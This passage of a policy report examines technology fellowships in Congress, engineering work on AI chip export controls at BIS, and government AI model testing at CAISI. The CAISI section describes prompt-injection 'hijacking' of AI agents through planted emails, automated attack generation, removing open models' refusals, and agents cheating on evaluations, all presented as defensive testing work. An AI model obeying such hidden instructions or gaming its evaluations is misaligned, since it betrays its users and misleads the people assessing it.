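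Shorr's interviews also raise some doubt about how much the fellows' technical training contributed. One of the fellows with the most policy experience attributed his success more to being an activist than to being an engineer, and thought the useful skill was breaking a problem into pieces that Congress could act on. Another was wary of being treated as an expert on every technology. If they are right, a fellowship that picked lawyers with some technical knowledge might do nearly as well, but Shorr did not interview non-technical fellows for comparison.

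TechCongress commissioned the study, and its founder helped choose the questions. Shorr says he was not trying to judge performance or look for weaknesses, and he put some of his suggestions for improvement in a separate confidential report. His interviews are therefore better evidence of what fellows do than of whether the programme works.

TechCongress itself advertises more dramatic results. Its *Our Impact* says that fellows helped organise the Senate hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and draft a House report on technology monopolies. It also credits them with "driving enactment" of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a law against imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Many people work on any law or hearing, and a fellowship programme has an interest in giving its fellows a large share of the credit. However, TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely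 manage to pass legislation during their term.

TechCongress' influence on how Congress recruits may be easier to see. It reported in its *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) that two senators had used its fellowship as the model for one they created with the Defense Department. If that is right, TechCongress also brought technical graduates to Congress whom it never selected or paid.

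In a survey included in the USAID report, the contractor asked offices that hosted AAAS fellows whether the fellow had done valuable work that nobody would otherwise have completed, which is close to a question about counterfactual impact. The average answers were very high, at 4.93 out of 5 in 2019–20 and 4.82 in 2020–21. But the survey was optional. It drew 14 responses in 2019–20, when USAID had 27 AAAS fellows, and 28 in 2020–21, when it had 38. Offices with a disappointing fellow may have been less likely to reply.

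The survey also went only to offices that had a fellow. It would have been more informative to ask offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one whether the work went undone or an existing employee did it. The contractor that wrote the report had also employed the fellows, so it had a stake in a good result.

The fellows were slightly less enthusiastic. They rated their impact on their office's work at 4.52 in 2019–20 (23 of 27 responded) and 4.25 in 2020–21 (all 38 responded). Their overall satisfaction fell from 4.39 to 3.80. Many blamed the pandemic, which stopped them travelling, and a badly handled change of employer. The report had no information on whether the work matched the fellow's expertise in 67 of 109 placements.

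### Why a high share of alumni in policy proves little

The share of a fellowship's alumni who work in policy can overstate the programme's effect, because it may choose people who already wanted to work in policy and were able to. Suppose a fellowship takes 20 people, and 16 of them work in policy five years later. The programme can truthfully advertise that 80% of its alumni stay in the field. But if 12 of the 20 would have found policy jobs anyway, the fellowship put only four people there, an effect of 20 percentage points.

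This error is called selection bias, and the way the programmes choose fellows makes it likely. TechCongress looks for potential leaders in technology policy and asks how applicants would use the fellowship in their careers. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme also wants to know what drives applicants to work in Congress. These are sensible ways to choose fellows, but they favour people who would probably have kept looking for a policy job after a rejection.

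Comparing fellows with applicants who almost won a place would be fairer than comparing them with all rejected applicants, many of whom the selectors may have rejected because they seemed less committed or less able. AAAS interviews about two candidates for every place, so each year it has a group of unsuccessful semi-finalists who closely resemble the fellows. Suppose that five years later 80% of fellows, 60% of these semi-finalists and 30% of all rejected applicants work in policy. The 20-point gap between fellows and semi-finalists would be a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect, whereas the 50-point gap between fellows and all rejected applicants could also reflect earlier differences in commitment and ability.

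The alumni figures from TechCongress and Horizon include no such comparison. They show where alumni went, but not how many would have gone there without a fellowship.

Fellowships may still have an effect despite this bias. Of the 109 AAAS placements in the USAID report, 58 went to people who had held postdoctoral positions, and many scientists at that stage know few people in Washington. Khan also reports that many TechCongress fellows arrive with no experience of government. A fellowship probably makes a bigger difference to these people than to someone who has already worked for a senator. But 18 of the 109 placements went to people from government organisations, some of whom might well have continued in public service without AAAS.

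A fellowship can also help someone who would have entered policy anyway, by getting her there sooner or into a better office. Career statistics that record only whether a person works in policy don't measure this benefit or the effect on the host office. When Horizon or TechCongress pays for a fellow, the office gains an extra worker without having to turn away another candidate. The fellow instead displaces the next applicant on the programme's list, so her own counterfactual impact depends on how much better she is than that applicant. The programme's impact depends on what the office would have done with no fellow at all.

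### The dispute over who pays

A fellow is free to the host office because someone else pays her. In October 2023 the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy's initial funding for Horizon was $2.9 million, and a 2023 grant from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, was $11.8 million.

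Critics saw this as a way for a wealthy donor to influence AI policy without the public noticing. A visitor to a senator's office may take a fellow for an ordinary aide and never learn who pays her salary. Critics also argued that Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks from future AI was drawing Congress's attention away from harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination. They said that a licensing system for advanced models, a policy popular among people worried about catastrophic risks, would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to some of those companies.

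Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected the charge of improper influence. The terms of the fellowship give them some support, because the host organisation supervises and directs the fellow's work. In a senator's office, for example, the chief of staff decides what the fellow works on, and the senator can ignore the fellow's advice.

However, a donor can affect policy without instructing fellows. Paying for AI specialists rather than, say, housing experts changes which subjects an office has the staff to pursue. The programme then decides which AI specialists to offer. A fellow who hopes to work later at a think tank funded by the same donor may also avoid annoying that donor. Supervision by the host office does not remove any of these influences, and a donor with different views about AI would have them too.

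Two months later Bordelon reported that AAAS's group of AI fellows in Congress had received substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. This was a more direct conflict of interest, because Congress was debating whether to regulate those companies' products. AAAS's announcement for 2025–26 lists AAAS, the Moore Foundation and partner scientific societies among the sponsors of the whole class, but does not specify who pays for the six AI fellows. AAAS does require fellows to be "free agents" who decide for themselves whether to accept a placement, according to *Step 7* of its application form.

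TechCongress has stricter published rules on money. It accepts no funding from technology companies or other corporations, and no single funder may provide more than 20% of its budget. It also states that funders have no influence over the selection of fellows, their training or the offices they join. Fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. They also follow the ethics rules for congressional staff and may have to disclose their finances. The 20% limit matters most for the programme's independence, because TechCongress could survive losing any one donor.

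The programmes continued to place AI fellows in Congress despite the controversy. Horizon's 2026 cohort is its largest so far, and AAAS recruited another AI group for the legislative branch for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Bordelon's reporting established where the money came from, but it is much harder to find out whether the money changed any policy. A researcher would have to compare offices that took a Horizon fellow with similar offices that wanted one but did not get one, to see whether their bills, letters and hearings on AI began to differ after the fellow arrived.

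## What do technical staff do in export controls, and how far do they shape decisions?

Engineers at BIS work on every stage of a chip control. They help choose how to measure a chip, tell companies which rules cover a product, review licence applications, investigate whether hardware has been diverted and explain the technology in court. Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and handles licences, does most of this work. A separate part, Export Enforcement, employs the agents who investigate violations.

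### Choosing what to measure

A rule against exporting "powerful AI chips" needs a number that exporters and investigators can check. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chips can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score for both.

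The operations must also be "dense", meaning counted without "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia often advertises speeds with sparsity, which doubles the figure. Its data sheet for the H200 chip lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, so an engineer has to halve that to 989.5 before multiplying by 16.

The manufacturers' specifications give these results for two Nvidia chips and one from its competitor AMD:

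| | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989.5 trillion | 1,307.4 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 20,918 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 |

Under rules BIS issued in October 2023, its strictest chip controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. A lighter tier of control begins at 2,400 for a chip of the H20's size. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after those rules came out, and its TPP is 32 points below the lighter tier's threshold, so the controls would have covered the chip if it had been 1.4% faster.

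BIS had tried to make this harder with a second test, which divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres. The test is meant to stop buyers from avoiding the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips. The H20 scores about 2.9, below the 3.2 limit for a chip of its performance.

Nvidia had adapted to an earlier rule in the same way. The original October 2022 controls applied only to fast chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which was as fast as its existing A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. BIS dropped the data-exchange test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20.

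The H20 was also more useful than its TPP suggests. When a language model answers a question, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, and the H20's memory is faster than that of the much more powerful H100. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed of exchanging data with other chips. Somebody who understood how companies run AI models had to notice that TPP doesn't account for memory speed.

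The next change, in January 2026, loosened the controls. BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X falls just below the TPP limit.

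This time BIS made it difficult to design a chip to fit a gap in the rules. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would not qualify. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment, which creates work for engineers outside government.

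The order of events suggests that the engineers did not decide whether China should get the H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, and senators objected in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Five weeks later, BIS published limits that the H200 met. Technical staff could still influence conditions such as the laboratory tests and the cap on shipments, which may have a large effect on how many chips arrive and who uses them.

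### Classifying products and reviewing licences

Exporters have to work out which controls apply to each product, and they can ask BIS when they are unsure. BIS handled 3,700 of these classification requests in 2023. It also determined in 3,411 cases whether a transaction needed a licence.

When a company applies for an export licence, a BIS licensing officer examines the product, the buyer and the stated use. An engineer may notice, for example, that a university has ordered far more computing power than its research project could need. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each makes its own recommendation. They have 30 days to do so, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency body called the Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior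 one. Engineers who want to work on export licences can look for jobs at these three departments as well as at BIS.

These reviewers do not always have the information they need. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reported that BIS kept its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people in other departments could open. Energy Department staff sometimes did not know a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing an application just to start the dispute process, because BIS would then have to share more information.

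BIS has also removed licence conditions that other departments wanted, even after the Operating Committee had agreed on them. The Defense Department identified seven such licences. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. The Defense Department's reviewers found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents. An engineer there could therefore write a condition to stop a buyer from passing on a technology and never learn that BIS had deleted it.

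Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, which included consulting other departments before changing conditions. But in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and all four remain open.

Political appointees have also become more involved in individual licences. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, and previous heads of the bureau rarely intervened in them. Several unnamed people told Bloomberg for an April 2026 report, republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who now runs BIS, has insisted on being able to review and block nearly every licence, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demands the final word. Another unnamed person, who was familiar with the bureau and defended its record, said the claim about Lutnick was false. This person agreed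 that the administration had taken more control of the bureau's work but denied that this had caused a backlog.

### Tracing diverted chips

BIS also checks what happens to goods after it approves them. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. An officer who visits a data centre can confirm that the servers are there, but may not be able to tell who is using them over the internet.

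Smugglers often hide the real buyer behind other companies. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS and one other agency led the investigation.

A buyer can also deceive the factory that makes the chips. Huawei used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren described by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires chip factories to check their customers more carefully. Enforcing the rule takes people who can judge from a chip's design whether the supposed customer could plausibly have produced that design.

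Engineers are also needed in court, where prosecutors have to show that the exported item needed a licence. That depends on the item's specifications and the rules at the time of export. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for 38 specialised engineers to determine whether items need licences and to testify in criminal cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026), an article by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Defence lawyers will look for errors in an engineer's calculations, so a mistake about sparsity could undermine a prosecution.

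### Staff, money and delays

Congress gave BIS much more money over the past decade, but almost none of the new positions went to licensing. GAO found that funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. More than half of the increase went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, and most of the rest went to enforcement. Export Administration, which handles licensing, went from 217 positions to 218.

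BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, up from 24,782 in 2013. Applications per funded position in Export Administration rose from about 114 to 174, although many of its employees do other work.

GAO could not determine how many people BIS needs, because BIS had not done a workforce plan for the whole agency since 2016. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model to support its more recent requests, but did not include the model in the material it provided. This makes it hard to say how much difference one more engineer would make.

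Many experienced staff have since left. Bloomberg compared the 218 positions with LinkedIn profiles and the bureau's website, and found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had gone by April 2026. Across BIS, staff numbers had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024, according to federal personnel data. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025, and the director responsible for semiconductor licences had left. Some of Bloomberg's sources said at least 15 licensing officers had gone. The person who defended the bureau described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs.

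The White House also lost expertise. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that the administration had gutted the National Security Council, which had driven export control policy. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

The departures' effect on licensing speed is less clear. Critics often compare the average processing times for fiscal year 2023 (38 days) and calendar year 2025 (62 days). But BIS reports that the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the increase came before the change of administration and the departures that followed.

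That average covers only the applications that BIS has finished, so one that has been waiting for 18 months does not raise it until it is decided. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) found that some applications had been pending for one to two years, while 56% of companies said that comparable ones used to take one to three months. A CSIS survey weighted towards semiconductor exporters also found much longer waits than the official average. Companies with delayed licences have more reason to answer such surveys, so these results probably exaggerate the typical wait.

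BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. Bloomberg's sources blamed staff losses, extra checks by senior officials and a months-long pause in licensing in early 2025. A defender of the bureau pointed instead to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

The administration also sees some of the slowdown as an improvement. BIS says it used to "rubber-stamp" applications, and that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences to sell to companies on the Entity List, the main US blacklist for exports. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16. The drop shows that the policy changed, but not that BIS has become better at telling dangerous exports from harmless ones.

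How much an engineer could reduce delays by joining BIS depends on their cause. If the bureau has too few licensing officers, one more could clear several hundred applications a year that would otherwise wait. But if applications are waiting for Kessler's approval, a new officer would mostly add to that backlog. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that both problems exist, and nobody has measured which is larger.

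BIS may hire more technical staff. Its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $303 million, including $6 million for 19 engineers. Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). This was 23% more than the bureau received in 2024, but Bloomberg reported that most of the increase was for enforcement.

BIS asked for $450 million for 2027. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that the 38 engineers would cost $11.7 million and that Export Enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, or almost ten new enforcement positions for every engineer. Congress granted less than half of the increase that BIS sought for 2026, so it may not fund all of these jobs.

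Pay may also improve for a few specialists. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil-service system, at salaries similar to those of senior federal employees. The Congressional Budget Office's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026) estimates that each expert would cost about $390,000 a year, including benefits and operating expenses. The hiring authority would expire after five years. The bill would most help BIS hire people it cannot attract now, such as experienced chip designers.

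### When officials ignored or needed expert advice

The work of technical staff affects policy only if senior officials use it. Three recent episodes give some idea of how often this happens, though accounts of two rely heavily on anonymous or former officials.

In September 2025 BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. Without such a rule, a blacklisted company can buy American technology through a subsidiary. But the rule would require exporters to find out who owns each customer, and Chinese ownership records can be incomplete or hard to obtain.

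Bloomberg's sources said career staff warned Kessler before BIS issued the rule that it would be hard to implement. Days after the rule came out, China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, and cited the rule as part of its justification. The United States then suspended the rule for a year under a trade truce. The person who defended the bureau disputed this account, including the claim that staff had warned Kessler.

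The episode shows that months of technical work can be lost in a negotiation that the engineers have no part in. Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, it does not quite show that officials should have listened to the experts. The experts reportedly warned that the rule would be hard to apply, but the administration suspended it because of a trade dispute, and Beijing might have reacted the same way to a workable rule.

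The allegations about smuggling are more serious. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (November 2026), former Commerce officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. CBS News published a second report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, on 3 December. According to the findings quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, and frustrated investigators began taking cases to the FBI.

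The department had defended its enforcement record before these reports appeared. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. He also said enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS had earlier put the average at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent, and that workload alone could explain why some investigations stalled.

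The 2025 administrative penalties do not show whether BIS is neglecting the smuggling of Nvidia chips. One settlement, with Cadence over chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million total, and BIS could win large cases like that while neglecting smuggling. The Super Micro indictment shows that at least one large investigation into servers went ahead. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

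If the former officials are right, investigators could identify a smuggling network and still be unable to stop it from within the department. They went to the FBI instead, using contacts and knowledge of the system that a newcomer would not have had.

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips suggests that technical staff influence how a decision is carried out more than whether it is made. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick over delays in blocking China's access to Nvidia chips, according to an Axios report relayed by Raw Story's *Trump's cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026), although the administration disputed this. BIS announced the rule a few days later. Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.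 Such a scandal can open a policy window, a short period in which a previously blocked change becomes possible.

Once senior officials wanted a rule, somebody had to make it workable. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with several problems that go beyond the basic requirement for a licence:

- A data centre may start renting computing power to Chinese companies long after it received its chips. The owner or operator must then get a licence, and centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain one.
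- Smugglers may route chips through countries with weak checks. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements.
- Online shops and social networks use the same chips to recommend products and posts. BIS exempted these systems because it does not consider them a comparable threat.

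The exemption for recommendation systems gives engineers the difficult job of working out how a data centre can show that a customer is ranking videos and not training a language model on the same hardware. The rule directs technical questions to the head of BIS's division for AI, computers and telecommunications, so the bureau's specialists will at least have a say in how companies interpret it. Engineers outside government can also propose changes through public comments, which BIS is accepting until mid-January 2027.

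### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government used export controls on AI models themselves. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using them (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law allows this because it can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

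The Commerce Department ordered export controls on Anthropic's two newest models after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic took both models offline to comply but disputed the government's reasons (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

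Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the order's controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce lifted them on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

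It is unclear who tested the models or advised Commerce on the order. CAISI is part of Commerce and has the relevant skills, but its staff may not have been involved. The testers' findings contributed to a decision that took two of the most advanced AI models off the market within three days of release. Few licensing officers will ever have that much influence over a single decision. If the hurried technical judgement about the safeguards was wrong, every user lost access for 18 days without good reason.

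### Are the controls worth enforcing?

The value of these jobs depends partly on whether the controls do any good, and experts disagree about that. Supporters argue that China would use more computing power to develop weapons, break into computer systems and spy. BIS gave similar reasons for its November rule. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors in a smuggling case told the court that keeping the chips out of China was a matter of "safeguarding our country's national security".

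Some critics doubt that the controls work well enough. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security quoted in CyberScoop, found that smuggling of the most advanced chips was widespread and that Huawei had still obtained some advanced manufacturing equipment. He blames this partly on a chronic lack of resources at BIS. If he is right, weak enforcement is a reason to hire more engineers there.

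Other critics think the controls can be harmful even when they work. American companies lose sales, and foreign customers may turn to competitors that don't need a US licence. Strict controls may also encourage China to develop its own chips sooner. Lutnick has defended selling China chips that are powerful but not the best available, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*. Someone convinced by these arguments may think an engineer who closes a loophole does more harm than good.

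Some of the work is useful on either view. An engineer who quickly recognises a harmless export to Japan keeps an American company from losing the sale and gives colleagues more time to examine a suspicious order from a new company in Malaysia. Accurate measurements also help under any policy, because a badly chosen threshold can block harmless products while allowing a chip like the H20 through.

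## What do technical staff do in federal AI testing, and how far do they shape decisions?

CAISI's engineers and scientists test AI models, but testing is voluntary, the results have no legal consequences, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its staff therefore have influence only when somebody else acts on their findings. At BIS, by contrast, an engineer's measurement of a chip can determine whether a company needs a licence.

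CAISI's careers page, updated in September, describes six small teams. The Cyber team tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Chem/Bio covers abilities such as designing biological molecules, and Agent Security attacks AI agents to see whether an outsider can take control of them. Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign models and writes memos for officials. Applied Systems studies how AI performs in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure what they are supposed to. Partnerships manages agreements with companies and helps write guidelines.

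### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers. It has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

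The agreements can give CAISI access to a model before and after its release. They also waive the developer's terms of service so that staff can try to break the model's safeguards, according to slides NIST presented in March. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff need this version to measure the model's ability, because they can't find out how much it knows about a pathogen if it refuses every question on the subject. They also need the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work.

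CAISI can test an "open-weight" model without an agreement with its developer, because the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

Staff then choose the tests. Public benchmarks let staff compare their results with other people's, but models can learn the questions, so CAISI also writes private tests and borrows others from organisations such as RAND and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

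Some tests require a lot of engineering. To study "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. An email in the imitation inbox might tell the agent to do something its user never asked for. CAISI also built a program that invents attacks, keeps the ones that work best and modifies them, because a fixed list of attacks often makes a model look safer than it would be against someone who keeps trying.

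Testers also have to check how a model got its score, because a model that finds the answer key may look more capable than it is. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

CAISI shares its results confidentially with the developer. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests through the task force that CAISI chairs. The task force also passes findings to national security officials. Only some of the work becomes a public report.

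### The assessment of GLM-5.2

One of the public reports covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how staff downloaded the model's weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They used a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to offer that version to customers. They reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor their own mistakes had weakened the model. They also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, since scores were 5–10% lower without it. Without these steps, the government could underestimate a foreign model because its testers had run it badly.

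CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and with three American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are six of the nine capability tests, with scores in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
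| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

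The mathematics test has become too easy to separate these models, so the two software tests are more informative. GLM-5.2 is less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. GLM-5.2's training data may have included some of the public problems, although the two tests also involve different kinds of programming.

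Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. An outsider relying on Z.ai's claims and public benchmarks could easily have missed this.

To summarise results from many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is:

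p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger has ten-to-one odds on the same task, or a 91% chance.

CAISI estimated overall abilities from 35 models' results on 15 benchmarks. Unlike a simple average, this method can fairly compare models tested on different benchmarks. However, it gives each model a single number, and a model may be good at science but poor at hacking, so CAISI estimated cyber abilities separately.

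Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

The safety results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

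None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the open-weight model. Against a CAISI program that invents attacks, it resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. That second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so a broader test could change the ranking.

CAISI discloses several other limits. It tried to get past the safeguards only by changing the prompts, but someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computer can remove the model's tendency to refuse, so the safety results show the minimum help a determined person could get. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the public versions may be less useful to a hacker than the table indicates.

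### What happens to the findings

Nobody could have recalled GLM-5.2 after the assessment, because people around the world had been able to download it for a month. The findings could still help an American company decide whether to build a product on the model. Supporters of chip export controls might also cite the six-month gap as evidence that the controls slow China down, while opponents might say that so small a gap isn't worth the lost sales. But no agency appears to have publicly linked a decision to the assessment.

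CAISI's work can affect decisions mainly through briefings to senior officials, fixes by developers, guidelines and standards, and purchases or other decisions by federal agencies.

The best-documented briefings concern the June order that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. CAISI seems to have tested the technology in the days before the order, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on its capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it described as the outcome of a struggle among officials, a former White House adviser and business leaders who had the president's ear. It also found that CAISI had only a peripheral role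 when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Reporters rarely learn what officials say in confidential briefings, so this account may understate CAISI's role. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that also supported Horizon, and the article argues for a stronger CAISI. Even so, the case suggests that good technical staff can be close to a major decision without much effect on it.

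Helping developers fix their own products is a more promising route for technical staff, because a company usually wants to know about a flaw before its customers do. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. CAISI's technical work clearly made the product safer, although another tester might have found the same flaws later.

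More recent examples are harder to find. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies chose not to publish.

CAISI also writes guidelines. By March 2026 it had released a draft on how to run automated evaluations so that others can understand and repeat them. It was also planning guidelines on the security of AI agents, and its request for information on the topic had drawn about 400 submissions. The guidelines are voluntary, and there seems to be no documented case of a developer changing its tests because of them. Much of this work was still in draft, so it is early to expect one.

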